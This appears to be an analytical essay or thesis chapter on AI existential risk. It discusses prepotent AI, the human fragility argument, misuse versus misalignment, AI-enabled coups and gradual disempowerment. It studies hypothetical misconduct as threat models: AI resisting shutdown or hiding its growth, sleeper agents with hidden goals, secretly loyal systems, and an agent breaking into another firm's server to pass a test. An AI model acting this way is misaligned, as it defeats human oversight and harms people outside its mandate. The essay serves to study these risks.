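Carlsmith's conditions explain why an AI might resist correction, but they limit his argument to systems that plan. A year earlier, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), had described a danger that would exist whether or not advanced AI planned anything. They wanted concepts that would remain useful as the technology changed, and they define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which may cooperate, compete or belong to different owners. This includes agents, tools and whole societies of machines.

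Critch and Krueger left agency out of their argument because they thought it was unnecessary. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but his reasons, such as instrumental convergence, seemed to assume that it would behave roughly like a rational agent. Critch and Krueger instead started from unstoppability and asked what it would mean for human survival.

### Prepotence

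An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would have both of these effects:

- Impact: it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- Unstoppability: no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

The requirement about agreement makes the definition of unstoppable hard to satisfy. Countries keep burning fossil fuels partly because each gains by continuing while the others cut back. If disagreement were the only obstacle, the burning would not count as unstoppable, because people could end it if they all agreed to. But the definition is weaker than it may sound, since Critch and Krueger specify that altering the nature of the impact does not count as stopping it. A transformation can therefore be unstoppable even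 if people can influence what kind they get.

Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI, which roughly needs to meet only the impact condition. Unsurvivable AI is a subset of prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions the human species could not survive. People might still be able to undo the effects of a transformative technology after its release. They can't undo the effects of a prepotent technology, but they might be able to direct them. After the release of an unsurvivable technology, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. A system can move into a narrower class after its release, for example by acquiring a new ability.

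Critch and Krueger mention another class between the last two, in which a prepotent technology leads to extinction even though people could have saved themselves at every point. They mostly set it aside because they suspect that prepotent AI may be unsurvivable by default, which would make the distinction less useful.

### Three abilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger list three kinds of ability that might make an AI prepotent, and none requires the AI to outperform people at everything.

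An AI system is technologically autonomous if it can outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new and independent research. Such a system might build prepotent AI if "whatever decision process determines its priorities" led it to, and that process could be a human committee. It might also expand its own activities until people could no longer contend with them, much as other animals can't contend with human industry.

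Fast replication could also make an AI system prepotent, if the system copied itself and consumed the Earth's resources faster than people could intervene. A virus can similarly kill an animal by taking its cells apart to make copies of itself. The animal's death is a side effect, and the virus doesn't need to be cleverer than the animal. It only has to overcome the immune system, which is one specific problem.

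The last is social influence, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that the Holocaust resulted in large part from one person's use of language during political unrest.

These examples differ in how well they support an argument that doesn't depend on agency. The person in the last one had aims, so his influence doesn't show that persuasive language would have similar effects if no one were using it to pursue an aim. Research that needs no human help probably involves planning, even if people choose the topic. The virus is the clearest case, because it has no model of the animal and no plan to kill it.

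### The human fragility argument

Unstoppable change could be good for people. Critch and Krueger give what they call the human fragility argument for expecting otherwise, which goes roughly like this:

1. People can survive only within a narrow range of physical conditions.
2. A prepotent technology would change the Earth globally, and nobody could stop or reverse the change.
3. Most changes on this scale would eventually push at least one of the conditions out of range.
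4. So a prepotent technology that nobody had made an effort to render safe would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

They list seven conditions that people need to survive: oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, tolerable radiation, air pressure, temperature, and digestible complex food. Machines need much less, and some already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. People can visit such places only with machines to keep them alive.

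The third premise is plausible because only one condition has to go out of range. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of the seven conditions has an independent 90% chance of staying in range through a global change. The probability that all seven do is 0.9^7, or about 48%. If each chance is 99%, the probability rises to about 93%. But an unstoppable change may continue, and if people had to get through ten such stages, their chance of surviving them all would be 0.99^70, or about 49%. Each extra condition raises the estimate of risk, whereas each extra premise in Carlsmith's argument lowers it.

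The result of this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the seven conditions are independent. But a developer who wanted to keep people alive would try to protect all seven, and one who ignored human survival might neglect them all.

### Is a random planet the right comparison?

Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly kill anyone who landed on it. But developers' choices aren't arbitrary, because they design products for customers who need air and water. They would quickly withdraw a factory system that suffocated its operators. The human population grew enormously as farming and industry transformed the Earth, largely because people were using both to produce things they needed.

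Critch and Krueger anticipate much of this objection. Their conclusion applies to a technology deployed "absent any effort to render it safe". They write that the risk from an actual technology depends on the distribution it comes from, which depends on how much care people take. They decline to estimate how much care would be enough, and cite conflicting research. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents implies that we should expect complex, tightly coupled systems to fail catastrophically, while studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

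Design protects people partly because they can reject bad products, and this protection is weakest against slow side effects. CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were useful and sold well. In 1973, scientists discovered that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and fourteen years later governments agreed to ban their production. If CFCs had come from a prepotent technology, scientists could have made the same discovery, but a ban would not have worked. Designers would have had to prevent the damage before release, when nobody knew about the problem.

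A prepotent system might also arise without anyone having designed it as a whole. Critch and Krueger imagine one group deploying a powerful system that lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, the system learns of it, and the combination is prepotent. Each group may have tested its own product carefully, but nobody has tried to make the combination safe for people. A single developer could also fail to recognise that its system was prepotent, and its safety work would then rest on false assumptions about what the system could do.

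However, the argument gives too little support for the step from being unable to stop a change to being unable to influence it. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch warns that if people "lose control of the knobs", the knobs may end up set wrong. But under his definition of prepotence, people don't necessarily lose control of every knob. For example, they might be unable to stop an industry from growing but still decide which gases it releases. The fragility argument applies fully only when people can neither stop a technology nor steer it away from conditions that would kill them.

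### How easily could people die out?

A human body may survive only in a narrow range of conditions, but that doesn't make the species easy to destroy. People live in many climates, build shelters and store food. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even an unprecedented global disaster doesn't automatically imply extinction. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and other means of survival would all fail. If a change is unstoppable, no intervention can end it, but people may still be able to adapt.

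In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes an attempt to find such an explanation. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for ways AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

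They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched every warhead. Engineered pandemics were a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of the people it reached would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Some communities would also isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but industrial gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet too hot to live on.

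Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, human helpers who would conceal its actions, and the ability to continue after society collapsed. Critch and Krueger hold almost the opposite view, that extinction could easily be a side effect.

I think his findings weaken the third premise of the fragility argument, because they show how much a global catastrophe could destroy without killing everyone. They are less convincing as evidence that extinction requires an objective. In the gas case, AI has to evade international monitoring because governments would otherwise shut down production. A prepotent industry that gave off such gases as waste wouldn't need to hide anything, because governments couldn't shut it down. The case also shows that changing a single condition,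 temperature, could be enough to cause extinction. Vermeer's team mostly studied whether AI could overcome human defences, whereas Critch and Krueger ask what happens if those defences have already failed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI would not need to act quickly once people had lost control, and might have billions of years to carry out its plans. More time makes extinction more likely even without a plan, since slow changes accumulate. But slow changes also give people time to move or build shelters, so extra time adds more to the danger from a determined opponent than to the danger from an industry producing waste.

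### "Misaligned" as the name of an outcome

Critch and Krueger define a misaligned prepotent AI as one whose deployment people could not survive. They chose this definition because people disagree about what would benefit humanity, which makes it hard to define alignment with all of them, but most can agree that extinction would be bad. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" for behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, and the same case often counts as misaligned under one definition but not the other.

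| Case | Critch and Krueger | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| An obedient system makes the Earth uninhabitable on a general's orders | Misaligned | Not misaligned, since it did what its user intended |
| Mining machines without objectives give off waste that poisons the air everywhere, and nobody can stop them | Misaligned | Not misaligned, since they have no objectives to go wrong |
| A system with a bad objective seizes power permanently but keeps people alive | Prepotent, but not misaligned | Misaligned |
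| A war leaves people too weak to survive the effects of a system that has not changed | Becomes misaligned | No change |

Critch and Krueger's list of risks includes one very similar to the last case, in which an AI becomes misaligned because people have become more vulnerable, even though the AI itself has not changed. Misalignment in their sense is therefore a relation between a technology and the world around it, and cannot be detected by inspecting the technology alone.

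The advantage of this definition is its generality. It covers obedient systems, systems without objectives, and harm that arises from many systems together, so nobody has to settle what kind of AI will exist before thinking about how people might survive it. The estimate of risk no longer needs P(A|T), the chance that transformative AI includes strategic planners. Let S mean that a transformation is unstoppable, and E that it is unsurvivable. Then:

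P(E) = P(T) × P(S|T) × P(E|S,T)

Because the classes are nested, this product covers every case. If P(T) is 0.7 and the other two terms have invented values of 0.2 and 0.5, the probability of an unsurvivable transformation is 7%. If careful development reduces the last term to 0.05, that probability falls to 0.7%.

The drawback is that the definition doesn't explain why extinction would happen. "Misaligned prepotent AI would cause extinction" is true by definition. Carlsmith's account at least gives a mechanism, since it is about planners that might resist correction. Critch and Krueger have to rely on the fragility argument to support the last term of the formula, and they still need a reason to expect unstoppable technology.

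The definition also makes their conclusion easy to misread. Someone who assumes the ordinary meaning of "misaligned" might take the fragility argument as evidence that AI systems will develop bad objectives, but the argument is only about whether people could survive certain changes to the Earth.

### Does an unstoppable technology have to resist?

A technology without objectives has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Unstoppability might therefore seem to imply the agency that Critch and Krueger left out. They grant that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly all the machines of 2020. On the web page for their report, Critch describes prepotent AI as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off, and resisting shutdown is an obvious way for a machine to be so. His example in the interview is a powerful system that looks after you but does not let you control it, which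 sounds like an agent.

Replication avoids the objection. Suppose a company releases the mining machines from the table, which run on sunlight and use a fixed program to recognise ore and assemble copies of themselves. Their number doubles every month, and after each doubling people can destroy up to a million of them. If there are 900,000 at the start, there will be 800,000 after one month, 600,000 after two and 200,000 after three, and people will destroy the rest in the fourth. If there are 1.1 million at the start, there will be 1.2 million after one month, 1.4 million after two and 1.8 million after three, and more than 400 million within a year. The machines have the same program in both cases and never resist, so the outcome depends only on whether people begin destroying them early enough.

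But people, unlike these machines, can learn. If, after the third month, people managed to destroy two million machines a month, the larger group would shrink too. Like Carlsmith's pathogens, a replicator without plans can win only by replicating quickly or by mutating. If copying errors produced a few machines that were harder to destroy, those machines would leave more copies, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

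Software can already combine replication with some planning. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. The prototype makes fast replication a more realistic concern, but it is weak evidence for danger without agency, because its ability to work out how to spread is part of what makes it hard to contain.

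People's dependence on a technology can also keep it going, even if the technology does nothing to resist being stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an institution's reliance on an AI process can sustain that process even when no single copy of the model runs continuously and the AI has no desire for self-preservation. Farming persists in the same way, since most people would starve without it. Critch and Krueger's definition leaves unclear whether humanity is "able" to do something that would kill most of its members. If it is, dependence alone would not make farming unstoppable, or an AI system that billions of people relied on.

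Even if dependence does count, the fragility argument doesn't apply to it well. People come to depend on a technology because it gives them something they need, so it is far from an arbitrary change to the Earth. It could still be dangerous, for instance if the system that grew the world's food gradually used up the world's fresh water. But people would have strong reasons to monitor such a system, and might be able to change how it worked without shutting it down. Critch and Krueger also consider an economy of automated firms that no longer needs people, and people who grow weaker because AI does so much for them. In those cases, the technology may stop serving human needs after people have lost the ability to do without it.

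A third possibility arises because the definition requires that people be unable to stop the AI's impact, whether or not they can stop the AI itself. Suppose a design tool invents an organism that spreads through the oceans and alters the atmosphere. People could delete the tool and still be unable to remove the organism. The tool might then count as prepotent even if it doesn't plan or copy itself and nobody depends on it. Whether it does depends partly on what it means for an AI to "bring about" an effect through something else, which Critch and Krueger leave open. They also exclude from their scope hazardous technologies that people develop with AI's help, though they think similar principles of oversight could apply.

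So change can be unstoppable without agency, but agency would make that more likely. A planner could hide its growth until people could no longer reverse it, or make itself indispensable, whereas a technology without plans would have to reach the same position by speed, accident or habit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a transformation would be unstoppable 20% of the time if it included strategic planners and 2% of the time if it didn't. Someone who gave planners a 90% chance would put P(S|T) at about 18%, while someone who gave them a 20% chance would put it at less than 6%. These estimates differ by a factor of about three, almost entirely because of the disagreement about agents, even though the definition of prepotence never mentions planning.

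## Catastrophes from AI that people direct: accident, misuse or structural risk

Critch and Krueger would call an obedient system misaligned if it made the Earth uninhabitable on a general's orders. Most people would blame the general. Better training couldn't have helped, because the system already did what he wanted. One can similarly argue of transformative AI as a whole that AI people direct may well cause a catastrophe, but the danger comes from people's bad aims, errors and rivalries, so it isn't misalignment. Whether that is right depends partly on how one classifies the harms, and the usual schemes place misalignment in different categories.

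### Three kinds of risk

By 2019, analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as with a fake video intended to disrupt an election. Accidents are harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misread its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these two categories were incomplete and added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

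Their example is the railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables meant that European armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a world war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking how much the risk would change if one person behaved differently. Taking a tool away from a malicious user, or making an engineer more careful, can greatly reduce the chance of misuse or an accident. A structural risk would stay about the same if one person changed their behaviour. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

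A single event can fit more than one of these categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but these pressures contributed to it, so hiring better engineers would have removed only part of the cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts this overlap and notes that reserving the word "structural" for cases where such causes are especially important would leave the category with vague boundaries.

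### Where misalignment goes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents broadly enough to include misalignment, since a system with the wrong objectives behaves in unintended ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction, alongside fabricated information and faulty code. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking, result from widespread use. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so an engineered pandemic might be a systemic risk under the Act and malicious use in the report.

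In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separate misalignment from misuse, mistakes and structural risks. They group risks by what drives them, because different drivers call for different safeguards. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural risks come from incentives and culture among many people, organisations or systems.

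| Scheme | Someone intends the harm | The system has the wrong objectives | The system makes an honest error | No single actor is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake | Structural risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk, roughly |

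Accident and misalignment are therefore separate categories only if "accident" means what Shah and colleagues call a mistake. In the other two schemes, misalignment is a type of accident, so calling a disaster an accident does not rule out misalignment.

Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. An assistant is misaligned if it confidently gives an answer that it knows to be wrong. But they count a system as knowing if the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. By this definition, a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, although it has no plan and no use for power. Carlsmith's definition, which concerns objectives,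 might not cover it. So researchers can find misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense even in a simple tool, but this is little evidence that more capable systems would try to take over.

Their definitions also depend on the developer's intentions. They define misuse and misalignment as harms the developer didn't want, which makes sense for a company protecting its models from hackers but works less well if the company's leaders are the threat. When a chief executive uses the company's own models to seize power, he isn't defying the developer in any ordinary sense, the system does as he intends, and nobody has made a mistake. The harm isn't structural either, because a change in one man's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

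Negligence is also hard to classify, since a firm may release a system it has good reason to think unsafe without wanting to hurt anyone. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter suggests that such cases fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replies that calling a product failure an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks the word "structural" does imply that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

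### Sorting four cases

The labels matter less than what would have prevented the harm. Three questions help to find that out:

1. Did the outcome match what the person directing the system wanted? If so, the harm is misuse.
2. If not, did the system's objectives fail, or its competence? A failure of objectives is misalignment, and a failure of competence is a mistake.
3. Does any one actor's choice explain the harm? If others in the same position would probably have done the same, the cause is at least partly structural.

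One way to answer the second question for an agent is to ask whether it would have acted differently if it had known about the harm. If so, it made a mistake; if not, its objectives were at fault. The third question is worth asking whatever the answers to the others, because competitive pressure can lead to any kind of harm.

A president who loses an election might stay in office by using AI to identify his opponents, draft emergency decrees and command armed drones. This would be misuse, because he intended the result. His choice explains much of it, since a president who accepted defeat would not have given the orders. But if the army rushed to buy the drones because a rival country was buying them, his opportunity had a structural cause, and a later president would have the same opportunity.

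A design tool might cause harm that nobody wanted. Suppose a seed company asks for a coating that helps crops sprout in dry soil, and the tool suggests one that works well. Ten years later, biologists discover that the coating kills fungi that nearby forests depend on. If the tool had no data about those fungi, it made a mistake. If it had the data but the company never asked it to consider forests, the main fault was in the request. If the developers had rewarded the tool for passing a toxicity test and it had learned to find chemicals that the test misses, Shah and colleagues would count that as misalignment, because the flaw came from training. But that flaw wouldn't give the tool any reason to resist when the company withdrew the coating.

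The third case involves two nuclear powers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a worry that AI could help states find missiles and submarines that used to be safely hidden. Each side would then fear losing its weapons in a first strike, and even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to act early in a crisis. In this hypothetical case, each country also installs an AI warning system, and commanders who once had twenty minutes to judge an alarm now allow themselves five. During a tense week, one country moves its missiles to protect them. The other side's system correctly reports the movement, its leaders take it for preparation to attack, and they fire first. Neither government wanted a war, and both systems worked. A more cautious leader might have waited that time, but anyone in the job would have had the same five minutes, so the risk is structural. If a system had instead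 reported missiles that weren't there, its error would have started the war, and the short deadline would still have made that error much harder to catch.

The hardest case to classify is one where a developer tells an agent to pass a security test and the agent breaks into another company's server, much as agents acted against real organisations during AISI's testing in 2026. The developer wanted the agent to pass, but not to break in. If the agent thought the server was part of the test, it made a mistake. If it recognised that the server belonged to someone else and went ahead because the answers were there, it put passing the test above its developer's wishes, and Carlsmith and DeepMind could both call that misaligned. If the developer had secretly hoped for the break-in, the break-in would be misuse. If the developer had skipped the usual isolation to keep up with a competitor's launch,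 the cause would be partly structural.

So human direction doesn't by itself rule out misalignment, although the seed company's tool had far less room for it than the agent did.

### When a person supplies the plan

Carlsmith's argument requires a single system to have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, but a catastrophe may only require that the people and machines involved have them between them. An intelligence agency could have a system that breaks into networks, writes persuasive messages and analyses foreign governments better than any human, but never decides what to do next. The agency's officers would choose which ministry to infiltrate, when to wait and how to respond if someone became suspicious. If the officers eventually gained permanent power, the rest of humanity would be as helpless as after an AI takeover.

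Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows this division of labour on a small scale. The worm did the damage, but people had to gather intelligence and spend years planning the attack. A system with much broader abilities could give its operators many more ways to gain power. If such systems arrive before reliable agents, as Drexler expected of AI services, the danger from people directing them will also arrive first.

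Carlsmith expected people to contain harm from systems that don't seek power, but the people who control those systems can resist those efforts. A ruler can move the servers, lie to inspectors and arrest whoever comes to switch the system off. Carlsmith's view remains plausible for the seed coating, because the company has little reason to defend a product that is killing forests. It is much less plausible when someone powerful wants the harmful result.

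Another obstacle for past rulers was their need for other people's help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. The report describes three ways that advanced AI could remove this protection, one of which is to let leaders replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure to modernise buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

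AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the loyalty into its successors, some of which would eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but only as demonstrations. The third possibility is that a few people gain exclusive access to AI systems with superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design and strategy. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the other forces from intervening.

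Forethought's argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence and strategic planning, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers. It doesn't claim that the AI of 2025 could carry out its coup scenarios. Those scenarios rely mostly on reasoning about what leaders would want and what their institutions would allow, so they are better evidence that such a coup is possible than of how likely it is.

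Most of these systems would be more than tools. A robot soldier has to adapt when its patrol is ambushed, and a secretly loyal system has to judge when to reveal itself. Both plan, and at least the second needs to understand power, so it could meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions. His argument still wouldn't cover a coup that went as its leader hoped, because it concerns power-seeking that nobody intended. A transformed world could therefore contain many strategic planners and still suffer a catastrophe that misalignment didn't cause. Whether such a coup counts as misalignment may depend on whose intentions count, since a secretly loyal robot wouldn't behave as the army that bought it intended.

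### Do a person and a tool form one agent?

Defenders of Carlsmith's argument can reply that the intelligence officers and their system together do everything that an APS system does. Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan by themselves, and perhaps it could also include a person, who does. If so, agency was present all along, and his argument covers the officers.

The reply is right that someone has to plan. But Carlsmith's third premise is about how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways, and no developer built the officers or chose their ambitions. The officers also intend to seek power. If officers and their tools counted as one misaligned system, every military coup would be an alignment failure.

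Treating the two as one agent would also hide practical differences. People who direct a tool have to send it instructions, pay for computing power and act on its answers, all of which may leave records or witnesses. A single AI could do most of its planning internally. This makes human plots easier to detect, though less so when the plotter has few human colleagues left to notice. Shah and colleagues add that AI might help people evade surveillance or help the authorities catch them, and say it is unclear which effect would be larger.

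People can also be deterred. Shah and colleagues argue that existing institutions prevent most deliberate, severe harm fairly well, partly because the police stop attacks and partly because the threat of prison discourages them. AI could weaken both protections by giving individuals weapons expertise and a large workforce, and by making them harder to catch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 if caught. If he has a 30% chance of getting caught, his expected loss is 15, so he has reason to hold back. If AI reduces that chance to 10%, his expected loss falls to 5, and the attack becomes worthwhile. Even then, raising the penalty or the chance of arrest could change his mind. It is less clear what would deter a misaligned AI, since prison would mean little to it, although one that expected to fail might also hold back.

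The last difference is how much one person can direct. Someone who spends ten minutes on each strategic decision can make about a hundred in a sixteen-hour day. An operation that needs 5,000 such decisions a day would take about fifty people, any of whom might reveal it. So a would-be ruler whose AI systems only carry out instructions would remain largely dependent on human helpers.

He could escape this limit by letting AI make the decisions, but that would bring back the danger of misalignment. A commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion on LessWrong argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to check it. Forethought considers a similar outcome, in which a coup succeeds with systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take over. I think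 this is the best reason not to treat misuse and misalignment as rival explanations of the same danger. They are different failures, but someone who misuses AI on a large scale may have to accept a high risk of misalignment.

### What obedience doesn't fix

Classifying a danger as misuse changes which measures might reduce it. Perfect obedience to the user removes none of the misuse risk, because misuse is harm that the user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that better alignment may even increase that risk. They write about artificial general intelligence that pursues goals and surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking. Someone who wants to use such an AI to establish a dictatorship needs it to carry out a long plan reliably, and he can't count on that if its goals differ from his.

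Some invented figures show how the two effects might combine. If the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 6% and the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 3%, the total is 9%, ignoring any overlap. Perfectly obedient AI would leave only the 3% misuse risk. If its obedience also doubled that risk by making plots easier to carry out, the total would be 6%, which is still an improvement. But if the misalignment risk had been only 1%, the total would have risen from 4% to 6%. Someone who expects few dangerous agents therefore has more reason to worry about the people directing AI.

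Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that alignment must increase misuse. An AI is aligned with some group of people, and the danger is to those outside the group. Aligning it with everyone whose interests matter morally would leave none of them exposed. Alignment can also be partial, or it can be static, meaning that a system's goals match its user's now but won't change with them. A statically aligned system is less useful for a long plot than one that keeps adjusting to its user, though it may later become misaligned.

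They are less hopeful about existing methods. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is meant to stop misuse, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it, leaving a model that still follows instructions well. A developer with bad aims wouldn't need to get around refusals, because he could use the same training methods to give the model whatever aims he liked.

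The remedies for misuse therefore depend on who might commit it. Against outside users, Shah and colleagues recommend limiting access to dangerous abilities, monitoring how people use models and protecting the models from theft. These measures do little to stop a company's own leaders, who may control them. Forethought recommends independent audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and sharing powerful systems among several independent groups. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought expects that no one person could remove others, such as government oversight.

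Obedience doesn't remove structural risks either, whether of a sudden war or a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. In the nuclear case, both warning systems already did what their owners wanted, and neither country could make itself safe by training its own system better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a case where rivals jointly limited a destabilising technology, at least for a time.

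## Losing control of society when no system is misaligned

People might gradually lose control of their societies through thousands of decisions that each made sense to the person making them, even if every AI system did what its user asked. This could be harder to notice than a war that two warning systems had helped to start while working as instructed. Gradual loss of control is the strongest structural argument that transformative AI could end in catastrophe, because it doesn't require an AI with a bad objective or a person with bad intentions.

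### What institutions need from people

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors named this danger gradual disempowerment. They start from the premise that governments and firms serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because they depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Anyone who can withhold something an institution needs has some influence over it, even without a vote.

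If AI lets machines do most work better and more cheaply than people, a state could fund and defend itself without its citizens' labour, and would have little incentive to represent them. Some political scientists explain unaccountable governments in oil-rich countries in a similar way, since rulers who live on oil revenue don't have to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them.

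Kulveit and his co-authors expect the economy, the state and culture to drift out of human control together. In their scenario, people lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions. AI produces more of what they read and watch, and some of it may exploit their weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the political result as a bureaucracy that AI runs effectively but in which citizens cannot take part.

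Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Firms that employ few people can still pay for lobbyists, while their former workers can no longer strike. A government with more influence over culture can make it harder for citizens to organise and so to defend their share of the economy. Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss of human influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. They argue that making each system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

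The argument depends on AI replacing people, whether or not the AI has goals. With translation, design and forecasting tools, people still write the specifications and decide what to build, so they can still refuse to do the work. However, Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes systems that can do most jobs unaided at about the cost of human labour. If firms deployed such systems widely, most people would lose the power to withhold their work. Such a transformation is therefore evidence for the first half of this argument, but not for claims about bad objectives.

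### Earlier versions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow catastrophe and rejected the usual picture of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part of his scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". Reported crimes, for example, are easy to count, and a police force can reduce the count by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. As optimisation gets stronger, the measure can keep improving long after it has stopped tracking what people care about.

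*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the mechanism as something special-purpose AI could drive, which would make it a danger from tools. Its author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, partly because it requires the gap between easy and hard goals to be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions.

Christiano's scenario, however, includes systems that don't do what their users want. In the discussion of his essay, he explained that he was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its user wants. He also thought that the slow part might be brief, with AI taking over perhaps a year or so later.

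Critch and Krueger's 2020 report comes closer to the structural argument. In its economic displacement scenario, automated companies outcompete human institutions, first in fields such as finance and manufacturing and then in mining and forestry. If these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have nothing to offer them in trade, and so no leverage over their waste or use of resources.

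The same report describes enfeeblement, in which people grow weaker in mind or body because machines do so much for them. They might then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. This could happen even if AI only gave advice. Critch and Krueger suggest monitoring abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span to detect any decline. They concede, however, that most research on how technology affects these abilities is observational, which makes it hard to establish causes.

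### A chain of firms

Suppose a supermarket, a flour mill, a farming company and a fertiliser maker supply a region with bread. The supermarket buys an AI system that gets better prices for flour by giving mills ten minutes to bid. The mill's managers used to take two days to approve a bid, so they let an AI system do the bidding. To bid that quickly, the mill needs to find out immediately how much grain it can get, so it starts buying only from farms with systems that reply at once. The farming company automates its sales, and then the fertiliser maker does too. Every owner has made a sensible decision, and bread is cheaper.

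Five years later, the river that waters the farms is running low. The farming company's system reports this openly. The owner tells it to use a third less water, and it obeys. Costs rise by 5%, which turns a profit margin of 3% into a loss, so the company raises its prices. Within days, the mill is buying from a farm upstream that uses as much water as ever. The mill's owners could insist on grain from farms that use less water, but then they would lose the supermarket's orders. No owner can redirect the whole chain, because each controls only one system in it.

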